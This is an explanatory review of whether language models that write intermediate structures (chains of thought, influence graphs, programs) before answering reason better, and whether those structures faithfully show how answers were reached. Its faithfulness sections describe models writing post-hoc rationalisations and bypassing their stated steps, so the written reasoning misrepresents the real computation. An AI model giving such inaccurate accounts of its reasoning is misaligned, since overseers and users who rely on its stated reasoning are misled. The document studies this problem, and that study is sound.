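# Sketching a structure before answering: does it improve a language model's reasoning, and does it show how the answer was reached?

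## What does it mean for a model to sketch a structure before answering?

A language model can answer a question directly, or it can first write an intermediate structure, which is anything it writes between the question and the answer. This may be a few sentences of reasoning, a small graph, a filled-in checklist or a short program. Researchers have tried many kinds since about 2021, mostly to make answers more accurate. An intermediate structure also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one. Because a structure can improve answers without showing how the model reached them, evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the other.

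### Two routes from question to answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Everything the model has written, including any reasoning before the answer, therefore becomes input for what it writes next.

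Call the question X and the answer Y. In direct answering the model samples Y from p(Y | X), the probability of each possible answer given the question. With an intermediate structure M there are two stages:

1. sample M from p(M | X)
2. sample Y from p(Y | X, M)

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, describe generation this way, and the X in the second line matters a good deal. The question does not disappear once the model has written M. It usually stays at the top of the text, where the model can still read it while producing the answer. So two routes lead to Y:

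- X → M → Y
- X → Y

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the same picture for written reasoning and call the second route a shortcut. At one extreme, p(Y | X, M) is the same whatever M contains, so the content of M makes no difference to the answer. At the other, p(Y | X, M) is the same whatever X contains once M is given, so all of the question's influence passes through M. Somov and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks and found that most behaviour fell between these extremes. The structure influenced the answer but did not fully determine it.

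### Four sketches of a falling glass

Defeasible reasoning is reasoning whose conclusions new information can overturn. One example, adapted from *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021), is the question "The glass fell; did it break? It fell on a pillow." A glass that fell has probably broken, but the pillow makes that less likely.

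A model could first write prose steps, known as a chain of thought: "Glasses often break when they fall. This one landed on a pillow. A pillow is soft and slows the glass gradually. So it probably did not break."

It could write an influence graph, in which each node is an event and each edge makes the next event more or less likely:

```
a pillow lay on the floor
   --more likely-->  the glass landed on the pillow
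   --more likely-->  the pillow absorbed the impact
   --less likely-->  the glass broke
```

A language model writes even a graph as text. In *Could you give me a hint?*, Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2021) had their model write graphs in DOT, a plain-text notation for drawing them, with "helps" or "hurts" on every edge. For human readers, they cut each graph to four nodes, because people found a single positive chain easier to follow. In order, these nodes are the context, the new situation, a mediator that explains how the situation bears on the hypothesis, and the hypothesis itself. The full graphs had eight nodes, with strengthening and weakening versions of most of these roles.

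A checklist for the same question might contain three items and a rule for combining them:

```
Is the object fragile?            yes
Did it fall far enough to break?  yes
Did it land on something hard?    no
Rule: "broke" only if all three are yes
```

And a program might look like this:

```
surface = "pillow"
hard = {"tile", "stone", "concrete"}
print("broke" if surface in hard else "did not break")
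```

The last three are typed structures, which have fixed fields instead of free prose. This makes experiments easier. If a researcher changes the third item of the checklist to "yes", the rule gives "broke", so the researcher knows exactly what the answer should become. With prose, it is often unclear which sentence carries the conclusion because, as Somov and colleagues point out, free-form reasoning contains a lot of redundant and stylistic text. Their experiments use a grading rubric, a set of yes-or-no sub-questions, a query over a table and a line-by-line trace of a running program.

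Unlike the other structures, a program can run in an ordinary interpreter, which then produces the answer instead of the model. The model therefore can't skip the program at the last step and answer directly from the question, although it still read the question when it wrote the program.

### Where the practice came from

The idea of picturing a situation before judging it is older than language models. *Reasoning about possibilities*, a review of the psychology, traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events and guide decisions. Craik thought that reasoning relied on verbal rules rather than these models, but the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird later developed a theory in which people do reason with them. Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014) set out a version of this theory in *Causal reasoning with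 mental models*. In their version, a person who hears that runoff causes contamination first represents the one possibility in which both occur. The other possibilities remain implicit until the person makes a deliberate effort to work them out.

Graphs of reasoning come from the philosophy of John Pollock. His *Justification and Defeat* (1994) defines an inference graph, whose nodes are steps of inference and whose links record which step supports or defeats which. In his standard example, an object's looking red is a reason to believe it is red, until one learns that red lights are shining on it. The lights break the connection between looking red and being red, without being evidence that the object has some other colour. The pillow does something similar to the connection between falling and breaking. Influence graphs come from WIQA, a 2019 dataset that pairs about 2,100 descriptions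 of processes with human-made graphs of how events in them affect one another. Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues saw a parallel between the two kinds of graph, matched their nodes role by role, and trained a model on WIQA to write influence graphs for defeasible questions. Pollock also gave rules that compute from an inference graph which conclusions stand, and built them into a program called OSCAR, but no such rule binds a language model to an influence graph it has written.

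Nye, Andreassen and colleagues brought a general form of this practice to language models in 2021. In *Show Your Work*, they trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote out the schoolbook steps: 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, carry 0; then the answer, 86. Later steps could use the digits already written. The researchers used a scratchpad because a model has only a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is little for a long sum.

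Training was not strictly necessary. When Nye and colleagues put four worked examples in a large model's prompt, it evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly, against 8.8% with direct answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used only worked examples in the prompt, for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Their baseline prompt gave a few questions with bare answers, then a new question for the model to answer directly. They then added worked steps to the sample answers, using the same eight hand-written examples for most of their arithmetic tests. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered directly and 9 when it wrote the subtraction and addition first. The answer could also be a list of commands. In an example for a household robot, a short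 explanation of what the user wanted came before the commands: find the energy bar, pick it up, find the user, put it down. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough without any examples.

Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, because their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before every answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this step-by-step reasoning emerges "implicitly through reward signals". The reward can be as simple as one point for a numerically correct answer, which Jia and colleagues used in one experiment. Such a reward reinforces steps that lead to right answers, whether or not those steps describe the computation that produced the answers. Some models let the user switch this behaviour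 off. Somov and colleagues did so with Qwen 3, a family of openly available models, to make it comparable with models that don't have the behaviour.

### Is the answer better?

Whether sketching a structure improves a model's reasoning is easier to measure than whether the sketch shows how the answer was reached. Researchers run the same test questions with and without the intermediate structure and compare scores. The most common score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy can overstate how well a model performs when one answer is much more common than the other, so some studies report precision, recall and F1.

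Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether an object broke, and 20 of the objects did. The model answers "broke" 10 times and is right 8 times. It raises 2 false alarms and misses 12 breakages, and its other 78 answers are correct.

| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are correct | (8 + 78) / 100 | 86% |
| Precision | share of "broke" answers that are correct | 8 / 10 | 80% |
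| Recall | share of real breakages that the model found | 8 / 20 | 40% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) | 0.53 |

A model that answered "did not break" every time would reach 80% accuracy on these questions without finding a single breakage.

We cannot tell from a better score how the structure was involved in producing the answer. On a benchmark of statements about tables, Somov and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 41% to 49% when models first wrote a query over the table, but the answers often did not agree with the query.

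### Does the structure show how the model reached the answer?

Wei and colleagues linked the two questions in 2022. They called a chain of thought "an interpretable window" that suggested how a model "might have arrived" at its answer, but noted that fully explaining the model's underlying computation remained an open problem. Many later papers leave out this caveat. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and estimated that 217 of them make a central claim that depends on the chain reflecting the model's computation. Among the papers on medical AI, the estimate was 14 out of 35. These figures are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers from excerpts.

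*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the basic distinction between an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will tend to produce plausible explanations, but they may not describe how it works. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, its persuasiveness makes things worse.

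Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that human judges cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better human performance with explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighting would not reflect the model's reasons.

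For intermediate structures, it helps to divide faithfulness into two parts. The first is dependence, which means that the answer changes as it should when the structure changes. Jia and colleagues call this necessity, and they stress that a transcript alone can't show it; someone has to alter the structure and check the answer. *Making Reasoning Matter (2024)* separates the question's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the written steps. If "pillow" is changed to "tile" in the question but the written steps about the glass stay the same, any change in the answer is a direct effect. If the question stays the same but the steps are replaced with ones written for a tile floor, any change is an indirect effect.

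Bypass is a failure of dependence in which the model computes the answer from the question without using what it wrote. It does not always reduce accuracy. Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds up the sides using 13, without mentioning a correction. The final answer is right, but following the written steps literally would not produce it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines a related term, post-hoc reasoning, as steps constructed to rationalise a predetermined answer. The two often occur together, but post-hoc reasoning can occur without bypass. A model might settle on an answer early, write steps to suit it, and then copy the answer from the last step. Editing that step would change the answer, even though the steps were a rationalisation.

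The second part is completeness, which means that the structure mentions everything that affected the answer. Suppose adding "my brother swears it broke" to the question about the glass flips the answer to "broke", but the steps mention only how thin the glass was. The steps are incomplete, however well the answer follows from them. Jia and colleagues express this requirement in information terms as I(X; Y | M) ≈ 0, meaning that once the structure M is known, the question X gives almost no further help in predicting the answer Y. Barez and colleagues set a looser requirement, that a chain disclose the critical causes but not necessarily every internal computation.

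Researchers disagree about whether an incomplete structure is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues treat completeness as one of several conditions that a faithful explanation must meet. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* argues that a chain can be faithful without naming a hint that swayed the answer, and reports cases in which part of the hint's effect passed through the chain. Some of this disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Treating dependence and completeness separately avoids most of it, because a result about one doesn't have to settle the other.

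Both properties are matters of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it is nearly always possible to find an input on which the explanation differs from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg considered it unproductive to refute explanations this way and called strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They asked instead how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task.

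## Did influence graphs help models and people answer better?

In 2021 a group of researchers, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether influence graphs helped a language model and people answer the same kind of question. Madaan and colleagues built CURIOUS, a system that writes a graph before it answers, and reported accuracy two to four points above the best earlier results. The gain was one to three points over a baseline that they apparently retrained without graphs. In *Could you give me a hint?*, they showed such graphs to human judges and reported a rise in accuracy from 50% to almost 70%, but most of that gain probably comes from how they picked the questions. The researchers also argued that CURIOUS's answers were faithful to its graphs, but their evidence was a correlation that could appear even if the graphs had no effect.

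### The task

Both studies used a task designed by Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*. Each question gives a premise, a hypothesis that the premise makes plausible, and a new situation. The model or person decides whether the situation strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. A situation is a weakener if learning of it would most likely make someone think the hypothesis is less likely to be true, and a strengthener if it would make them think it is more likely. In the example of the falling glass, the pillow is a weakener.

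The questions come from three datasets, each extending an older one. δ-SNLI starts from pairs of sentences in which the first neither implies nor rules out the second. δ-ATOMIC starts from everyday events and their likely causes and effects. δ-SOCIAL starts from statements of social norms, which serve as hypotheses without a premise. Crowd workers then wrote the strengtheners and weakeners.

| Dataset | Premise | Hypothesis | Strengthener | Weakener |
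|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | Old man crafting something in his workshop. | An old man is working. | The man is serious and is surrounded by workers. | The man is wearing pajamas and is chuckling. |
| δ-ATOMIC | PersonX has a pool party | Because PersonX wanted to hang out with friends | It was PersonX's birthday | PersonX was having a family reunion |
| δ-SOCIAL | (none) | You should help your family with funeral expenses. | They have asked you to chip in | You are not financially stable to help out |

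Direct answering already worked well on these datasets. Rudinger and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model often used to classify text, and it answered 78.3% of δ-ATOMIC, 81.6% of δ-SNLI and 86.2% of δ-SOCIAL correctly. Always giving the more common label would score 50% to 52%. Part of the reason is that a model can often guess the answer from the wording of the new situation. A version that saw only the new situation, with no premise or hypothesis, still scored 65% to 72%, because people asked to write weakeners fall into habits that a model can learn.

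Human accuracy on the same three datasets was 78.2%, 83.6% and 87.6%, which seemed to leave little room for improvement. However, these figures are close to the rates at which a majority of three raters recovered the writer's intended label, and a split vote seems to have counted as a miss. A model that scores higher may simply have learned the writers' habits from tens of thousands of labelled examples.

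### Learning to write graphs from waves and wind

Nobody had a large collection of influence graphs for these questions, so the group relied on the graphs from *WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019), which has 2,107 graphs for 379 short paragraphs. One paragraph describes how wind creates waves, which hit the rocks on a beach and break off tiny parts. Crowd workers filled the nodes of a fixed template by answering five questions about a paragraph. Every edge is marked plus for "helps" or minus for "hurts".

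The signs make it possible to calculate an answer. To find out whether a change leads to more erosion, one multiplies the signs along the path:

```
storm --(+)--> wind blows harder --(+)--> bigger waves --(+)--> more erosion
   (+) × (+) × (+) = +      a storm leads to more erosion

no wind --(-)--> bigger waves --(+)--> more erosion
   (-) × (+) = -            no wind leads to less erosion
```

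Tandon and colleagues used such paths to produce 40,695 questions, some with "no effect" as the answer. BERT, another small language model, read the paragraph but not the graph and got 73.8% right, while people got 96.3%.

The first attempt to help a model with generated influences used these same questions. In *EIGEN*, Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2020) trained the language model GPT-2 to write events that help or hurt a given event. They gave these sentences to BERT as additional text, and overall accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.9%. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 64.0% on questions about changes from outside the paragraph, such as a storm, but fell from 79.7% to 73.6% on questions about changes to something the paragraph mentions.

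The gain seems to come more from supplying missing background knowledge than from improving reasoning in general. Accuracy rose by seven points on questions with one edge, one point on those with two, and almost nine points on those with three, the longest chains. The researchers suggested that the generated events helped to connect distant causes and effects in the longest chains. But that doesn't explain the large gain on questions with one edge, where there is nothing to connect, or why the gain was so small on questions with two.

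### How CURIOUS used a graph

CURIOUS works in three stages: one model writes a graph, a second model repairs it, and a third uses it to answer.

The generator is a text-to-text model trained on WIQA. During training it received a paragraph, a situation and a hypothesis, and learned to write the matching graph. The researchers then gave it the premise, situation and hypothesis of a defeasible question, without training it on any graphs for such questions. Three of the eight nodes come from the question itself, namely the situation and the "more" and "less" versions of the hypothesis. The generator has to come up with the other five. For the glass, a full graph might contain:

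| Role | One version | Opposite version |
|---|---|---|
| Context | a pillow lay on the floor | the floor was bare |
| Situation | the glass fell on a pillow (from the question) | the glass fell on stone |
| Mediator | the pillow absorbed the impact | the glass took the full impact |
| Hypothesis | less likely that the glass broke (from the question) | more likely that the glass broke (from the question) |

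In a sample of 100 graphs from the generator, 70 had the same text in two or more nodes, even in nodes that should have been opposites. *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) describes MERCURIE, a system in which the same group had already built a corrector for this problem. Training a corrector requires pairs of faulty and sound graphs, and repairing graphs by hand was too slow. The researchers therefore trained another generator that was also given whether the situation helped or hurt the hypothesis. Its graphs had fewer repeats, and the researchers trained the corrector to turn the original generator's graphs into graphs like these. The average number of repeated nodes per graph fell from 2.11 to 1.25, though nearly half of the corrected graphs still had at least one.

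In the last stage, RoBERTa turns the question into one vector and each of the five new nodes into another. A mixture of experts then combines them. This is a set of small networks, the experts, along with a gating network that gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. CURIOUS has two mixtures, one after the other:

```
graph    = p1·E1(node 1) + p2·E2(node 2) + ... + p5·E5(node 5)
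combined = pG·EG(graph)  + pQ·EQ(question)
```

The first mixture weighs the nodes against each other. The second weighs the whole graph against the question, and a final layer uses the result to choose "strengthens" or "weakens". The design lets the system ignore an unhelpful graph, which is useful because many graphs contain errors.

CURIOUS discards the signs that label the edges, and its mixtures do not use the edges at all. The classifier receives five additional sentences, each with a known role, and no rule like the multiplication in WIQA could produce the answer from them. The results are therefore evidence of the value of those sentences more than of the value of a causal graph.

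### How much accuracy improved

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. The paper does not give the second row's figures for every dataset, but they can be calculated from its counts of answers that changed.

| Version | δ-ATOMIC | δ-SNLI | δ-SOCIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, earlier published result | 78.3 | 81.6 | 86.2 |
| No graph, rerun | 78.0 | 82.5 | 87.6 |
| Uncorrected graph added as text | 78.8 | 82.2 | 86.7 |
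| Corrected graph added as text | 79.5 | 83.1 | 87.2 |
| Corrected graph, graph network | 78.9 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Uncorrected graph, mixture of experts | 78.5 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| CURIOUS (corrected graph, mixture of experts) | 80.2 | 85.6 | 88.6 |

Madaan and colleagues compared CURIOUS with the published results in the first row, which gives gains of 1.9, 4.0 and 2.4 points. The rerun is a fairer comparison because it is more likely to share CURIOUS's training settings. Rudinger and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, while the CURIOUS paper lists thirty. The longer training may be why the rerun did better than the published results on two of the datasets.

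The choice of baseline matters most for graphs added as plain text. MERCURIE reported an average gain of 1.2 points from adding corrected graphs this way. Against the rerun baseline, the average gain is about 0.6 points, and the model did slightly worse on δ-SOCIAL with the graph text than without it. Uncorrected graphs added as text improved results only on δ-ATOMIC.

CURIOUS did better than the rerun on all three datasets, but it also got many questions wrong that the model without a graph had answered correctly:

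| Dataset | Test questions | Fixed | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-ATOMIC | 4,138 | 294 | 207 | 87 (2.1 points) |
| δ-SNLI | 1,837 | 124 | 68 | 56 (3.0 points) |
| δ-SOCIAL | 9,439 | 398 | 302 | 96 (1.0 point) |

On δ-ATOMIC, about one answer in eight changed from right to wrong or the reverse, with seven newly wrong for every ten that CURIOUS corrected. Some of these changes may not come from the graphs, since training the same network twice also produces models that disagree on some questions. The net gains passed the paper's significance tests, but those tests only account for chance in the choice of test questions. The paper does not report how much accuracy varied between training runs.

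The paper's table of dataset sizes is also wrong, apparently because two labels were swapped. It lists 9,438 test questions for δ-SNLI and 1,836 for δ-SOCIAL, but the totals here and the counts in Rudinger and colleagues' own paper are the other way round. This doesn't affect the accuracy figures, but with the sizes corrected, the largest gain comes from the smallest test set.

The corrector and the mixtures both seem to have helped. Without the corrector, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on δ-ATOMIC, 1.8 on δ-SNLI and 0.4 on δ-SOCIAL, though the drop on δ-SOCIAL was not statistically significant. The mixtures did better than plain text by 0.7 points on δ-ATOMIC, 2.5 on δ-SNLI and 1.4 on δ-SOCIAL, though the difference on δ-ATOMIC was not significant.

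They also did better than a graph convolutional network, even though they ignored the connections between nodes. A graph convolutional network uses those connections to update each node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours, and the researchers suspected that this spreads errors from bad nodes to good ones.

### Did the graph help, or the larger model that wrote it?

The generator in CURIOUS was probably about 80 times larger than the classifier that answered the questions, which had only 133 million parameters, mixtures included. The paper does not state the generator's size, but it took the method unchanged from *Could you give me a hint?*, where the generator was T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters. MERCURIE also used T5-11B, for both its generator and its corrector. The MERCURIE and CURIOUS papers report the same number of repeated nodes for every dataset, both before and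 after correction, so their graphs are probably the same.

The gain might therefore come from a large model passing knowledge to a small one. A large model is more likely to have learned that a pillow softens a fall, and a small model can use that fact if the large one writes it down. This would still be a useful result, but it would not show that a model reasons better when it sketches the situation first.

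The corrector learned from graphs whose author had seen the answer, so it could have learned to phrase nodes in a way that favours one answer. The classifier could then have picked up this hint without following any chain of events. Training a classifier on the graphs alone, much as Rudinger and colleagues did with the situations alone, could check for this, but neither paper reports doing so.

*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) had one model write short statements of fact and another use them to answer questions from NumerSense, a test of everyday knowledge about numbers. Statements from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 improved T5-11B's performance by 10.5%, and statements from a 6.7-billion-parameter version improved it by 5.0%. The size of the model writing the statements clearly matters. But GPT-3 also improved by 9.0% when it used its own statements,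 which couldn't have contained knowledge from a larger model. Transfer of knowledge from a larger model probably explains part of the gain in such systems, but it can't explain all of it in every case.

*DREAM* (2021) ruled out another explanation, that the benefit comes from the data used to train the generator. Its generator described the scene behind a question, and these descriptions improved accuracy more than training the answering system directly on the generator's data did. The CURIOUS researchers did not make the corresponding check, although their generator had learned from WIQA and their classifier had not.

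CURIOUS also had no control for the additional text. The classifier might have gained as much from a paragraph of ordinary prose of the same length, or from the same sentences with their roles shuffled. In the closest prose counterpart, *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision* (2021), Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues trained models to explain in free text why a situation strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. Most of the explanations were trivial, and the models found it harder to predict and explain an answer together than to explain a known one. This suggests that good prose explanations were hard to get from the models of the time, but the study didn't compare prose with graphs. A study of causal graphs with the missing controls didn't appear until 2026.

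### Did the answers depend on the graphs?

Madaan and colleagues cited Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, but defined faithfulness narrowly, as the correlation between correct graphs and correct answers. They found that 82% of the graphs were correct when CURIOUS answered correctly, compared with 42% when it answered incorrectly. They concluded that the model uses the graph as well as the question.

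This does not follow, because an easy question is easier both for the generator to graph and for the classifier to answer. Suppose a classifier never uses the graph, and 800 out of 1,000 questions are easy. The classifier answers 95% of the easy questions correctly and 50% of the hard ones. The generator, working separately, produces a correct graph for 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones.

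| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Right answers with a correct graph | 684 | 20 | 704 (82%) |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Wrong answers with a correct graph | 36 | 20 | 56 (40%) |

A classifier that doesn't use the graph gives 82% and 40%, almost exactly what the paper reports. The mutual information between graph and answer, I(graph; answer), can therefore be high even when the classifier doesn't use the graph to produce the answer.

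The 42% figure also has problems. It comes from an error analysis of 50 questions, and the paper's description suggests that the model had answered these correctly before it received a graph. If so, the figure covers only answers that CURIOUS turned from right to wrong, and bad graphs are probably more common among those than among wrong answers in general. The error analysis also lists this same 42% as cases where the graph was good but "ineffective", because the gating network mostly ignored it.

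The weights in the second mixture show how often this could happen. The authors used entropy to measure how evenly CURIOUS divided its weight between graph and question. An even split would give 0.69, and putting all the weight on one side would give 0. The average was 0.08, equivalent to a split of about 98.5% to 1.5%, so CURIOUS usually relied almost entirely on one or the other. On average, the graph got more of the weight when the correct answer was "strengthens", and the question got more when it was "weakens". The authors guessed that language models are better at describing events that lead to other events than events that prevent them, which would make graphs for weakeners less useful.

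The weights can't show whether the model bypassed the graph, though a low weight on the graph suggests it did. The gating network receives both the graph and the question, so a graph could influence the answer by changing the weights, even if it then gets almost none of the weight. The weights also differed between "strengthens" and "weakens". The gating network isn't given the correct answer, so it must have had some information about the answer before it divided the weight. Only a test that edits the graph could show that the answer depends on it, and the CURIOUS paper has no such test.

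### Graphs as hints for people

In *Could you give me a hint?*, Madaan and colleagues tested whether the graphs could help people with the same task. They started with 2,000 questions, each already answered by three human judges for Rudinger and colleagues. The majority had been right on 1,745 and wrong on 255. To make a harder test, Madaan and colleagues used all 255 questions the majority had got wrong and 255 it had got right, so the majority's accuracy on these 510 questions was exactly 50%.

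New judges then answered the 510 questions, each shown beside a graph reduced to a chain of four nodes. The judges came from the same pool of 230 qualified workers, of whom only 12 took part. The majority answer was correct on 69.8% of the questions. Accuracy rose most on δ-ATOMIC, from 41.8% to 65.7%, and least on δ-SNLI, from 46.1% to 55.3%.

No new judges answered the questions without graphs, so any improvement may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. The first group had answered half of the test questions wrong, compared with 13% of the full set of 2,000. People get a question wrong partly because it is hard and partly through bad luck, such as a moment's inattention. The bad luck does not carry over to new people, so on average they will do better on those questions even without help. They will also do worse on the questions the first group got right, because some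 of those answers were lucky. Statisticians call both effects regression to the mean. In the full set, the two effects would cancel out if the groups were equally good. In the test, the improvement would outweigh the decline because a larger share of the questions were ones the first group got wrong.

Many of the earlier failures may also have been close calls. When Rudinger and colleagues had raters check their datasets, split votes were more common than majorities for the opposite label, for both strengtheners and weakeners. The result on such a question could easily change with another three people.

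The published counts allow a rough correction. An accuracy of 69.8% on 510 questions means 356 right answers. The paper reports that 113 of the earlier failures became successes, so the other 243 right answers must come from the 255 earlier successes, 12 of which became failures. If the 255 were a random sample, the same rate of loss among all 1,745 earlier successes would mean about 82 new failures:

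```
Before:  1,745 right out of 2,000                = 87.3%
After:   1,745 - 82 + 113 = 1,776 out of 2,000   = 88.8%
```

The gain on the original mix of questions is therefore about 1.5 points, not 20. Even this is uncertain, because it rests on a count of 12 and on a comparison between different groups of workers. The graphs may still have helped more on the hard questions than on the others, but their effect can't be separated from luck without a group that had no graphs.

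A majority of the judges called the graph helpful for 47% of the questions, relevant but not helpful for 25%, and irrelevant or misleading for 11%, with no majority for the rest. The authors noted that their study could not show whether a graph led people to an answer or merely reinforced one they already had in mind.

Of the judges who found the graphs useful, 49% picked the mediator node as the most helpful part and 32% picked the context. CURIOUS gave the most weight to the opposite situation, then to the context nodes, and the least to the mediators. The authors suggested that people use mediators to confirm what they believe, while a model benefits more from information that is not already in the question. But the judges could not have picked the opposite situation, because the researchers had removed it from their graphs.

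## When does writing out steps beat answering directly?

Writing out steps helps most when a question calls for calculation or formal logic. In studies up to 2024, the average gain was 7 to 14 points on such questions and less than one point on everything else. Writing out steps has since helped reasoning models on some other tasks too, by as much as 12 points in one 2026 comparison. On others it makes almost no difference, and on a few it lowers accuracy. The small gains from influence graphs in CURIOUS fit this pattern, because its questions were about everyday situations and needed no calculation.

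### The evidence up to 2024

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed published results and then ran their own tests. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct-answer prompt, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

| Type of task | Average gain from steps |
|---|---|
| Symbol manipulation, such as sorting words or tracking an object | 14.2 points |
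| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points |

These averages could be too high, since researchers who propose a chain-of-thought method have a reason to publish the results where it works. Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, which don't have this problem. They gave 14 models questions from 20 datasets, once telling them to think step by step and once telling them to answer immediately. The largest gains from thinking step by step were 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 41.6 points on MATH, which is harder. On commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension questions, the models did about equally well with either prompt.

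The researchers call a problem symbolic if people would naturally solve it in an agreed formal system. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic, but working out where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water is not, even though thinking of a waterfall takes some reasoning.

Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, commonsense or what the researchers call soft reasoning. Across 14 models, writing out steps gave a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 comparisons on these datasets. Of those gains, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two broad multiple-choice exams that include some mathematics. The researchers split the exam questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. This is strong evidence that calculation was responsible, but it is less useful for deciding in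 advance when to ask for steps, because the equals sign sometimes appears only in the response.

There were exceptions. Writing out steps helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA and 6 on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries told in ordinary language. Both datasets consist of questions designed to need several steps.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

A written solution does two jobs: it sets up the problem and it carries out the working. One of the study's example questions has Courtney report 48 people and Kelly reply that this overstates the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the two jobs are:

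```
Plan:       1.20 × actual number = 48
Execution:  actual number = 48 / 1.20 = 40
```

To find out which job matters more, Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan as a Python program or, for logic questions, as logical formulas. The model then either answered directly or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, ordinary software executed the plan, using a Python interpreter for mathematics and a theorem prover for logic.

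For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately gave only a small part of the benefit, and most of it came when the model also worked through the plan in writing. Software did better still in most cases, and the researchers concluded that chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. This helps explain why writing out steps helps little on commonsense questions, where even a good plan leaves little to compute. An influence graph is closer to a plan than to an execution, since it lists what bears on the answer without calculating it.

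### Switching reasoning on and off

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and they wrote out steps because they were prompted to. Reasoning models do this without being prompted, and many have a setting that turns their "thinking" off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

The largest gains in such comparisons come from some of the stronger models. *ActuBench* (2026) tested six pairs on multiple-choice questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98% with thinking on, at 4.7 times the cost. The average gain across the six pairs was only about 3.5 points, so the other five must have averaged about 1.6. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 2 points lower with thinking on.

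*AstroAlertBench* (2026) asked models to sort astronomical observations into five classes. Thinking raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, with 1,500 questions in each run. The paper reports that larger models gain more, but only among models that could use thinking successfully, and it tested five model families. The accuracy gains are hard to reconcile with a rule that writing out steps helps only in mathematics and logic.

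Writing out steps helps much less on other tasks. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. Thinking changed accuracy by no more than 2 points for any of the three models, though one, Qwen 3, took 21 times as long per prediction. Accuracy may understate the benefit. In one setup, the correlation between Qwen 3's predictions and people's answers rose from 0.504 to 0.590, which can happen if wrong predictions move closer to the right answer.

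Whether thinking is worthwhile can also depend on the consequences of a mistake. *UtilityBench* (2026) mixes questions that a model should answer with questions it should refuse. With thinking off, four models were right on 58% to 68% of the first kind and 79% to 86% of the second. Thinking improved all four on the questions they should answer, and a benchmark with only those questions would have shown only that improvement. But thinking also made the models answer more often, including when they should have refused, and a combined score that accounts for the consequences of errors did not consistently improve.

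These comparisons also show how much models can do without a long chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 85% of the actuarial questions with thinking off. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that thinking improved results on fewer than half of the mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 4, and helped notably only on the hardest problems. But a model with thinking off may still write steps in its visible answer, so neither result strictly measures what a model can solve without writing out steps.

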